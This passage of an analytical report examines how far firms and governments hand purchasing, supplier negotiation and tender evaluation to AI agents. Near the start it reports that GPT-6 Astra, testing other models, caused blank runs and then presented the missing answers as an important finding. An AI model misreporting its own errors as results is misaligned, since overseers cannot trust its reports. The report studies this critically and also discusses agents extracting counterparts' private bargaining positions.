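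In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work the two models produced. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A person who received that report would have had to notice the error before they could fix it.

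In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

These results support the claim that AI can score well on benchmarks and still perform poorly at a real job. They are less useful for predicting how long people will keep the work. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test leaves out the tasks AI has mastered, it will keep showing AI failing at the rest. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI can meet the whole standard for it, so a buyer's job could look secure for years and then lose several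 tasks in quick succession.

None of the 11 tasks involved negotiating with a supplier or obtaining a permit. Some parts of procurement are more routine than Epoch's research and should be easier to automate. Others depend on dealing with people who have their own interests, which the test didn't measure.

### Agents that do the adapting

An obvious weakness of the electricity precedent is that an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. A sufficiently capable agent could connect itself to the developer's accounts, study years of old emails to learn which suppliers deliver late, and write the new approval rules. That might make the slow last stage of adoption much faster. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general objection. Its author accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies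 that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Some of the best evidence that agents can do such work comes from a project that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the CRUX team describes asking an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code and complete the steps Apple requires before an app can go on sale. It did so almost without help, making two errors and spending about $1,000, according to a summary of the evaluation on daily.dev. The app, which guided breathing exercises, was far simpler than a battery, but the agent took it from an idea to public release.

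But Apple still had to accept the app, and a more capable agent would still need that acceptance. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect capabilities to keep growing but think people can still prevent AI systems from gaining too much power. For the battery, outsiders hold much of the relevant power. An agent might write a flawless fire plan, but the town decides who may approve it. The lender decides whose judgement to trust with its money, and the power agency wants $20 million of security from somebody it can hold to the contract.

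These outsiders don't necessarily require a person at each step, though. The power agency's claim on the security is the same whether a human buyer or a purchasing agent chose the faulty inverter. Liability gives the developer a strong reason to avoid mistakes, and therefore to use the agent if it makes fewer of them. Lenders can also come to trust agents after seeing how they perform, though that will take far longer for transformers than for valves. People are more likely to keep this work where a law or contract requires a named individual, such as a licensed engineer, to take responsibility.

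The outsiders may also come under strain. The CRUX team concluded from its experiment that agents would soon be able to flood the App Store with low-quality apps, and warned Apple before publishing. If permit applications take almost no effort to prepare with agents, a town with three reviewers could receive ten times as many applications, which would give it a reason to let software review them.

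## How far firms have handed purchasing and negotiation to agents

Firms have handed the most purchasing to agents in tail spend, the many small purchases that buyers rarely have time to negotiate. The grid battery's buyers, for example, will bargain hard over a transformer but pay the list price for cable ties. Several large companies now let software negotiate these small purchases and close the deal.

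The best-documented example is Pactum, whose software negotiates with suppliers through a chat window. Its agents usually work at the third level of delegation, within limits the client sets.

### How an automated negotiation runs

*The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, by Pactum's co-founder and chief executive, Korjus, describes the process. The client first lists the terms open to negotiation, such as price and payment date, and states what each is worth to it, which Pactum calls a value function. Further settings fix the opening offer and the worst terms the client would accept.

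The client and Pactum agree in advance on what will start a negotiation, such as a new purchase request in the client's system or a change in the market. In one of Korjus's examples, a 30% fall in dairy prices within four months prompts the software to ask suppliers for cheaper dairy products.

The value function lets the software compare offers that differ in kind. Suppose the battery developer spends $100,000 a year with a valve maker, pays after 30 days and can borrow at 8%. A simple value function for discounts and later payment would be:

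value to the developer = $100,000 × (discount + 0.08 × extra days ÷ 365)

The supplier's cost follows the same formula with its own borrowing rate in place of 8%.

| Offer | Worth to the developer each year | Cost to a supplier that borrows at 20% | Cost to a supplier that borrows at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% discount, payment after 30 days | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 0.5% discount, payment after 75 days | $1,490 | $2,970 | $870 |
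| No discount, payment after 98 days | $1,490 | $3,730 | $560 |

The developer has almost no reason to prefer one row to another, so the software can put all three offers to the supplier at once. A supplier short of cash will give the discount, while one that can borrow cheaply will agree to wait 98 days, which costs it $560 and gives the developer nearly $1,500. Pactum calls these "multiple equivalent simultaneous offers". When a contract has many negotiable terms, the software samples very many possible contracts to find good ones. If the supplier proposes something else, the software calculates a counteroffer within the client's limits.

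Anything outside those limits goes to the client's staff, and a supplier who gets stuck can contact a support worker. Once the two sides agree, the software generates the contract, sends it to both to sign and updates the client's records. A client can therefore still sign off on the contract even though none of its staff took part in the negotiation.

How much else people do depends on the purchase. For a one-off order, the software can settle the supplier's quotation without a person before the order goes out. When the software collects competing quotations, a buying manager can choose the winner, which puts the software at the second level.

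In Pactum's system, rule-based software chooses the strategy and calculates the offers, because people can trace how it reached them. Language models gather information about suppliers and personalise the messages. Pactum's results are therefore evidence about a fairly narrow program working from a client's list of acceptable concessions, and provide little evidence of how well a language model would bargain if it chose its own strategy.

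### From Walmart's pilot to the newest figures

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and in 2022 about a fifth of them had standard terms that were often never negotiated. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022), co-written by a Walmart manager, reports the retailer's early results. In January 2021, Walmart's Canadian business began a three-month pilot with Pactum that covered things its shops use, such as carts and fleet services, but not goods they sell.

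Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and helped write the scenarios. The software asked for later payment or a discount for paying early. Walmart could end these contracts immediately, and the software could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice instead. It reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers that took part, against a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5% of the spending it negotiated. After Walmart extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the software closed deals with 68% of the suppliers approached and saved 3% on average.

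Often nobody had negotiated the terms these savings are measured against, so the savings don't show that the software bargains better than a person. The buyers had also picked suppliers whose terms had clear room for improvement. But a firm with no staff to spare for these contracts would otherwise save nothing on them.

By late 2022, Walmart had also begun to use the software for transport rates and some goods for resale. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart uses it at scale for payment terms and price discounts.

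The newest figures come from Pactum, which has an interest in them. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than 50,000 negotiations by its "Campaigns" agents, which put the same request to many suppliers at once. It says that 63% of the suppliers contacted start to negotiate and that the discounts total more than $21 million. That is about $420 per negotiation, excluding any benefit from paying later. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* says that more than 50 companies run $55 billion of spending through its software and typically cut costs by 1% to 7%. The $55 billion is a poor measure of how much the agents have negotiated, because some clients also use the software to check purchase requests. Pactum says the water and waste company SUEZ, for example, eliminated 80% of its manual reviews this way.

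Deal sizes vary widely between clients. According to Pactum, one global manufacturer has completed more than 11,000 negotiations covering $131 million of spending and saved $1.2 million. The average negotiation covered about $12,000 of spending and saved $109, or 0.9%. Half a day of a buyer's time on such a deal would probably cost the company more than $109.

Honeywell, an industrial group, uses the agents for much larger deals. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports that they have concluded more than 2,500 negotiations over about $500 million of spending, an average of about $200,000 each. One negotiation saved $65,000 without a buyer's involvement, Pactum says.

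Suppliers seem to tolerate the software. Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign on payment terms preferred it to a human negotiator. In the original pilot, 83% of the suppliers interviewed found it easy to use, but Walmart interviewed only those that had reached a deal. Several would still have liked to negotiate face to face. A teaching case on Walmart and Maersk by Youngdahl, Patel and colleagues also mentions difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers.

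### Other firms keep more of the decision

Other large companies have delegated less than Walmart. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) give examples from their research on firms that use AI in their supply chains. They sort the systems into three stages, which correspond roughly to the four levels.

| Firm | What the AI does | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
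| A multinational utility | Flags contracts due for renewal and drafts the new ones; staff decide whether to send them | Drafts |
| Maersk | Negotiates prices with suppliers; an expert approves the final agreement | Recommends and a person decides |
| Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom | Negotiates maintenance and operations contracts; people keep the critical decisions | Between recommending and acting within limits |
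| Walmart | Agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval | Acts within set limits |
| Advanced Micro Devices | Marks up confidentiality agreements | Acts within set limits |

In Maersk's system, an agent conducts the whole negotiation with a supplier, and a human expert decides whether to accept the agreement. Because the expert didn't take part in the negotiation, they may find it hard to tell whether a better deal was available.

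In a similar case, *Flowr* (2026) describes a stock-ordering system for supermarket chains that drafts a week's purchase orders, lists the reasons for each quantity and supplier, and queues doubtful items for a person to review before confirmation. Supply chain managers rated the orders 4.7 out of 5. The work had previously taken them several hours in each planning cycle, so the system could save a good deal of labour even though it doesn't place orders itself.

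### Agents that buy software

In November 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced agents for AWS Marketplace, its online shop for business software. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a company can give an agent a budget for certain products, authorise some purchases in advance and set rules that send other purchases to a person. The agents work at the third level within those rules.

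An agent asked to build a company website with a login page can choose an outside sign-in service, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month to build a working prototype. Previously it might have had to wait for somebody to approve the purchase. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the shop, argues that the product manager who asked for the website may not know which service to choose anyway.

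Mistakes in buying software are unusually easy to recover from. If the agent picks a poor sign-in service, the company loses a month's fee and some of its developers' time. The battery developer, by contrast, can't try a transformer for free before buying it.

A buyer with permission to spend money still has to check whether a new vendor will keep the company's data safe. In a survey by the review site G2 in June 2026, 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor. AWS is working with two compliance companies, Drata and Vanta, to let buyers examine vendors' security records inside its shop. Drata's chief executive says that a review can cover 50 to 60 requirements and that its agent reduces weeks of correspondence to minutes. For each requirement, the agent quotes the passage in the vendor's documents that supports its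 conclusion, so that a reviewer can check it. The agent makes a recommendation, but the buyer's IT team may still have to approve the vendor.

AWS lets each company decide which other purchases need a person. Yanchyshyn says a company can ask for human approval of everything, but that speed matters most at the moment. Bill Fitzgerald, a Vanta executive, expects agents to take over more small, frequent purchases, but says a person will always be involved in deals worth seven, eight or nine figures. All these companies sell products for automated purchasing, and their statements describe what customers can do but don't establish how many have let an agent buy anything.

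Levelpath, which also sells procurement software, launched a product called Ranger in October. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement* that companies can switch its agents' actions on or off at each step. For smaller invoices, an agent looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with the contract and the order, and sends it for payment. It refers exceptions to a person and gives a written reason. This is again the third level.

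A company can also let a Ranger agent approve requests but not reject them, so that every rejection comes from a person. This protects employees from unfair refusals by software. But people then see only the requests that the agent hasn't approved, so a dangerous part that passes the agent's checks is approved without human review. Someone relying on people to catch bad designs would want the opposite arrangement, in which the agent can reject requests but only a person can approve them.

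### Willingness and practice

*Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey in which 82% of senior procurement leaders were open to letting AI agents negotiate purchases for them and 6% were already doing it. The research firm Foundry surveyed 240 leaders in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region in January and February 2026. Their companies had revenues of at least $500 million, or $750 million in North America. Zycus, which sells procurement software and employs Jain, sponsored the survey.

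Six per cent of 240 is about 14 respondents. Even if Foundry had drawn its sample at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. Smaller companies may differ from those surveyed, and several products, including the AWS agents and Ranger, appeared after the survey. The 82% is weak evidence of what these companies will do, because saying it is open to an idea doesn't commit a company to it. Zycus also has a commercial interest in a wide gap between the two figures, because it sells software that promises to close it.

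The respondents' two biggest obstacles concerned governance, ahead of data quality, skills and connecting the software to existing systems. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt more slowly than the technology improves. Some companies said their purchasing runs autonomously from start to finish, but the survey's report treats their share as an upper bound because their answers about governance and results didn't support the claim.

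### How spending limits rise

Firms seem to trust an agent gradually, raising its spending limit in steps. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that makes purchasing agents, gave the fullest description of this process in October 2026 on a podcast by the venture capital firm a16z. Bao (鲍) published a Chinese account of the conversation, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*.

According to Keil, no company lets an agent negotiate entirely by itself on the first day. At first the agent proposes a move in each round, and a person approves it before anything goes to the supplier. The person's feedback teaches the agent how that company likes to buy. The company then trusts the agent to negotiate without approval for each move, first in a negotiation worth $10,000, later $20,000 and eventually $100,000 or more.

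Small purchases are a natural place to start because, Keil says, large companies rarely negotiated purchases below $50,000 before they had agents. He sees almost no risk in using an imperfect agent for these, since a poor negotiation is better than none. That is roughly true of the price, but the agent could still agree to a late delivery date or annoy a supplier the company needs.

A simple model shows why the limit rises and why it might stop. Suppose a buyer's time on a negotiation costs C, and the agent's deal is worse than the buyer's by a fraction d of the contract's value. The agent is the cheaper choice for any contract worth less than:

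spending limit = C ÷ d

If a buyer's time costs $2,000 and an agent's deals are 2% worse, using the agent saves money on contracts worth less than $100,000. If the deals turn out to be only 0.2% worse, that limit rises to $1 million. A company might pay a team $500,000 to negotiate a $300 million contract. Using an agent instead would save money only if its deal were less than 0.17% worse.

A company can measure d quite well for small orders because it places so many of them. But it may sign a $300 million contract only once in several years, and each one is different, so it has little evidence that an agent would do as well as its own people. If agents came to negotiate better than people, d would be negative and this calculation would set no limit. The company would then need some other reason to keep people, such as a supplier that insists on dealing with a person.

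For long-term supply contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Lio keeps engineers in the process and its agent advises them. In one example, a supplier asks for 10% more because oil has risen by 10%. The agent tells the human negotiator that only 30% of the part's materials depend on oil, so the fair increase is about 4%. (Thirty per cent of 10% is actually 3%, and on a $300 million contract the difference is worth $3 million.)

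Much of the work on such contracts is also barely recorded in a company's purchasing system. Keil says that a record showing $8,000 of aluminium may have 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets behind it. He adds that when a company is building an aircraft, overlooking one email about a part arriving two weeks late can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Spending limits are a poor safeguard against a bad design, because the part that makes it dangerous may be cheap. A gas sensor for the battery might cost a few hundred dollars, well below any limit that Keil mentions. A developer that wanted a person to catch a wrongly specified sensor would need limits based on what a part does as well as what it costs.

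### How suppliers treat an automated buyer

Suppliers may charge a machine more than they would charge a person. In *AI and Procurement*, Ruomeng Cui, Meng Li and Shichen Zhang tested this in a field experiment with a trading company. They asked wholesalers for prices and varied whether the buyer appeared to be a woman, a man or a chatbot. The experiment took place on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform in China, where buyers and suppliers deal with each other through built-in chat, according to Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence, too*.

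The chatbots received higher quotes than the human buyers, except when they indicated that a smart algorithm would help choose the supplier. One plausible explanation is that wholesalers assumed a plain chatbot wouldn't notice a bad price, though suppliers who now deal with far more capable agents may no longer assume this. The result suggests that firms may gain less from automating than they save in wages, because suppliers may charge them more.

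An agent's negotiating style also affects the outcome. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments in which people played the supplier and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. Two used business students in a laboratory, and one used professional negotiators online. A chatbot instructed to be competitive won larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. But people trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the result and were more willing to deal with it again.

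The battery developer would probably do better using the competitive chatbot to buy valves that many firms make. Using it to negotiate with a transformer maker that has a four-year order book would be risky, because the maker can easily serve another customer first.

### When both sides use agents

Suppliers can use agents too, in which case two programs bargain with each other. The largest test so far is a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues organised at MIT and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The paper's first version covers about 120,000 negotiations, with 253 entrants from more than 50 countries. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

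Each entrant wrote instructions for the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. Entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp and revise their instructions. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other in three situations: the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The chair sale was only about price, but the other two involved several issues, so both agents could gain by trading concessions. The organisers scored the agents on what they won for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, the impression they left and how quickly they finished.

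Friendly agents reached more deals, so they did better overall when there were several issues to trade. In the deals they reached, however, they won less for themselves than colder agents did, while dominant agents won more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that one entrant told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its counterparts often walked away, which left it with little.

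Before each negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, worked out its aims, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it should walk away. Human negotiators are advised to prepare the same way, but few could do so for nearly 400 negotiations in a row. NegoMate reached a deal 81% of the time. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, and still left one of the best impressions on its counterparts.

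The agent that claimed the most value had induced its counterparts to reveal their private bargaining positions. The counterparts rated it among the worst to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. Its creator worked for a company that supplies AI negotiation to large corporations, so the people who build commercial systems probably know that agents can be induced to reveal this information.

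A purchasing agent holds information that such an opponent would want, including the highest price its owner would pay. Pactum uses separate rule-based software to calculate offers, which could make that information harder to extract if the language model never sees the limits. The competition didn't test that arrangement, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

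The finding about friendliness may not apply to Walmart's smallest suppliers either. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, notes that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. The company gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained for a week without asking them for approval. This was close to the fourth level, with the budget as the main limit. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

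Anthropic also ran two versions of the market in which some people had the company's strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, and others had its smallest, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, and the average price was about $20. The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

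Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. Instructions had clear effects in the MIT competition, but all its agents ran on the same model, and it included hundreds of times as many negotiations, which made effects easier to detect.

If purchasing follows the same pattern, a firm with a weaker agent could overpay by about 10% without knowing it. Firms that suspected this would have reason to buy the best agent available, even if they couldn't measure the benefit.

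Newer tests reproduce more of what makes commercial buying difficult. *Business Arena* (2026) lets agents choose from 965 offers from 831 disguised suppliers, based on real Alibaba listings. Some suppliers exaggerate their quality or promise impossible delivery dates, and an agent can find this out only by ordering from them and remembering what happened. *BazaarBench* (2026) compares what agents say with records of what they own and have already promised. The comparison can reveal that an agent has sold the same item to two buyers, even if each conversation looks reasonable by itself.

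*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates sellers that can change both their prices and how they present them in response to an AI buyer's choices. An agent that reliably finds the cheapest of ten existing quotations may do worse once suppliers have learned which kinds of quotation it misreads, a problem that testing on a fixed set of offers can't reveal.

Speed may distort these markets as well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for customers looked for restaurants and contractors, which had agents of their own. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search system showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended strongly to accept the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

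With a purchasing agent like that, the battery developer would tend to buy from whichever valve maker answered first. A firm whose sales staff replied the next morning would lose orders to one whose agent replied in seconds, even if the slower firm made better valves. The slower firm would then have to automate its sales to survive, much as Critch expects in his story of the production web. The developer could avoid this quite easily by having its agent wait until a fixed deadline before comparing quotations.

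## How far governments have handed purchasing to AI

Governments have delegated less of the buying decision than Walmart has. In the United States and China, AI drafts documents, checks bids and makes recommendations, but people still choose the winner and an official signs the contract. Albania has announced an AI system as its minister for public procurement, but officials still make the decisions there.

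One reason is that a government has duties to bidders that a firm doesn't. The grid battery's developer can choose a valve maker because its buyers like the owner. A public buyer generally has to judge every bidder by the same published criteria, give the losers written reasons and keep records for auditors. Losing bidders can also appeal. In the European Union, a public buyer must normally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a large tender and signing the contract, to give the others time to object. In the United States, a prompt protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit body that works for Congress, usually puts the contract on hold for up to 100 days.

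These duties rule out some of what commercial agents do. Pactum's software may privately agree a discount with one supplier and later payment with another, which would be hard to reconcile with equal treatment in a tender. Written reasons are also a problem, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a score that it reached in some other way. But appeals provide a check that private purchasing lacks, because a losing bidder has a strong reason to read the evaluation closely, even if a busy official only skimmed it.

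### One tender, stage by stage

Suppose a town wants a battery to keep its hospital running during power cuts. The table lists each stage of the purchase and a system that does similar work. All the systems belong to US federal agencies, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies.

| Stage | What the town has to do | A comparable system | Level of delegation |
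|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Decide whether to buy a battery at all | GSA's Acquisition Analytics sorts past purchases into categories | Drafts at most; officials decide what to buy |
| Specification | Set the capacity, safety features and delivery date | AcqBot, which the Pentagon was testing in 2023, writes contract documents for staff to correct | Drafts |
| Call | Publish the requirements and invite bids | GSA's Solicitation Review Tool flags technology tenders that omit accessibility requirements | Recommends and a person decides |
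| Evaluation | Compare the bids with the published criteria | GSA's CALI, still in training in 2023, compares bids with the requirements | Recommends and a person decides |
| Award | Check that the winner is fit to hold the contract, then sign | The Army's DORA collects the company's records and fills in the form | Drafts; an official signs |
| Contract management | Check deliveries, pay invoices and agree changes | In 2020, a tax agency program added a clause on banned telecoms equipment to over a thousand contracts | Between drafting and acting within set limits |

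DORA and the tax agency's program follow fixed scripts and are much simpler than current AI agents. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has also offered its staff general-purpose chatbots through a site called GenAI.mil. These chatbots can draft most of the documents in a tender.

The specification is the important stage for a design-only AI, because its design would enter the process there. Evaluators check whether each bid meets the specification and rarely ask whether the specification makes sense. If the design calls for the wrong gas sensor, a bidder may lose points for offering a better one. Keeping people in the evaluation therefore does little to catch a bad design unless someone with engineering knowledge has already examined the specification.

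### Who can bind the US government

A US federal contract normally needs the signature of a contracting officer. This official holds a written certificate, called a warrant, that gives them personal authority to commit the government, usually up to a stated value. If a general without a warrant promises a company a contract, the promise doesn't normally bind the government. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that an official lacks the authority they appear to have. A warrant is much like the spending limits that firms set for their purchasing agents, except that only a person can hold one.

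Another rule reserves "inherently governmental" functions for government employees because these functions are closely tied to the public interest. Examples include deciding what to buy, voting on the panel that selects a supplier and awarding the contract. The rule is meant to stop agencies from outsourcing these decisions to private companies, so it isn't clear how it applies to software that an agency runs itself. But federal guidance from 2011 warns that a contractor's advice can be so extensive that it pre-empts the official's decision. An AI that ranks twenty bids for an official who has no time to read them could have the same effect, and a private company will often have supplied the AI.

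In a current lawsuit, a company alleges that the Army used AI inappropriately in awarding a $450 million contract, Robles (2026) reports in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* The allegation may be wrong, but Robles also reports that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations, so the practice has gone beyond announcements. Federal rules have long required the official who selects the winner to exercise independent judgement, and a signature alone wouldn't prove that the official did so.

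No federal acquisition rule specifically governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The FAR Council writes the government's purchasing rules. General duties of fairness and record-keeping still apply, but each agency has to work out how they apply to AI, and companies may have to sue to find out where the limits are. AI-written replies to market research are also inundating agencies, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*.

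Small purchases would probably be the easiest to delegate further, as they were for firms. Since October 2025, federal employees with government purchase cards have been able to buy most goods worth up to $15,000 without asking for competing quotations. Without competing bids, a supplier that is not chosen has little to appeal against. An AI agent could choose the goods, though an employee would still be responsible for the card.

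### Assisted evaluation in China

In China, a committee evaluates the bids for large public projects. The country's Tendering and Bidding Law requires the committee to have an odd number of members, at least five, and at least two-thirds must be technical or economic experts. Each member is personally responsible for the opinions they give. The committee recommends candidates to the buyer, which chooses the winner unless it has authorised the committee to choose. The buyer then issues the notice of award and signs the contract.

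In May 2024, the General Office of China's central government called for combining tendering with AI and other digital technology. Local trading centres, which host tenders for public bodies, already use software for part of the work. Hubei province calls its programme "machine-managed tendering". Such software checks whether bidders hold the right licences, does the arithmetic on prices and looks for signs of collusion. For example, if two supposedly competing bids carry the same hardware identifier, one computer probably produced both. An expert reading the printed pages could not see this.

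These checks have fairly definite answers, but experts still have to score things like the quality of a construction plan. The software therefore operates at the second level, where it recommends and people decide. An expert who gives a bid a much lower score than the software proposes may have to explain why, while one who accepts the proposed score probably won't. The law holds experts personally responsible so that they will judge carefully, but this could make them more likely to follow the software.

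### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. It helped people find documents and use the site, according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) notes in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

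On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence, to oversee public procurement, according to the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025). He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Akin describes the appointment as symbolic, and it had little legal effect. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella.

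Fourteen months later, Rama still described most of Diella's work on tenders as future work. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of a November 2026 event, quotes him as saying that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system and that Diella was "preparing" to help with specifications, price ceilings and bid evaluation. Diella would also compile a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. On 17 November, the public broadcaster reported that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

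The government also says that humans will still make the decisions. That would put the planned system at the first or second level, far below what the title of minister implies. In 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the software seemed likely to at least partly decide which bids won, though the government hadn't published details of how it would work.

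The timetable is also unclear. The Media and Information Agency's undated page *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister aimed to use AI in procurement in the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported the same minister as saying that it would start that autumn and that the state would trace money from the tender to the tax record. Until the new system is running, Diella's known practical work is mainly helping people use a government website.

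### Would removing officials reduce corruption?

The case for taking officials out of tenders is strongest where people bribe or threaten them. Prosecutors investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

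In December 2025, an operation by Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors and the National Bureau of Investigation led to restrictions on eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). By August 2026, prosecutors had charged both but had not indicted anyone. The investigation was still under way when Diella completed its first year as minister in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

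Software cannot be bribed or threatened as an official can. An auditor can also change the name on a bid, rerun the evaluation and see whether the score changes, a test that nobody can run on an official. If the state keeps the exact version of the software it used, a losing bidder's lawyer could ask for the same test. Proving that an official took a bribe usually requires a witness or a money trail.

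The main reply is that influence moves to whoever configures the system. Say the town receives two bids for the hospital battery. Bidder A offers to deliver it in 12 months for €10 million, and Bidder B in 18 months for €9.4 million. The software gives the cheaper bid 100 points for price and the faster bid 100 points for delivery, and on each criterion it reduces the other bid's points in proportion.

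| Weight on price | Weight on delivery | Bidder A's score | Bidder B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 95.2 | 93.3 | A |
| 90% | 10% | 94.6 | 96.7 | B |

An official who knew roughly what each company could offer could choose the winner by choosing the weights, even if the software then calculated the scores correctly. The same method works with human evaluators. Competitors can object to weights that the government publishes in advance, but they can't object to a hidden instruction in the software or a secret change to its list of reliable suppliers unless the government discloses it.

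Putting every tender through one system also means that anyone who gains control of it could rig them all. Suppose a country runs 1,000 tenders a year and corrupt officials rig 50 of them. If a single system replaces those officials and there is a 2% chance each year that somebody gains control of it, the expected number of rigged tenders falls to at most 20 a year. But in a year when somebody does gain control, all 1,000 are at risk. If each rigged tender is worth €100,000 to a criminal group, control of the system could be worth €100 million a year, so the group could afford to spend far more on corrupting it than on bribing any one official.

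Both arguments therefore depend on who controls the settings and who can inspect them. The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over tenders that prosecutors say officials rigged, though Diella's development was not among them. The government says people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* found the extent of human oversight unclear and warned that the system could be biased or manipulated. An independent body with access to the settings would partly answer this objection, but it would need skilled people whom nobody could bribe or threaten either.

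An honest evaluator also can't help much when there are no competing bids. Rama said that 23% of Albanian public contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. He also said that officials negotiated directly with a company, without a competition, in 2.4% of procedures in the latest full year, down from 31% in 2012. If his figures are right, Albania made most of that reduction before Diella had any part in evaluating tenders.

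## AI in environmental review, planning and building permits

Officials still make the final decision on permits, much as they do in government procurement. In US environmental reviews and English planning applications, AI helps them by finding documents, sorting comments and drafting reports. The clearest exception is rooftop solar power in the United States, where software issues some permits before any official has looked at the design.

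### How a NEPA review runs

If the power line from the grid battery has to cross federal land, the developer needs permission from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much federal land. The bureau may have to review the environmental effects under NEPA before it decides.

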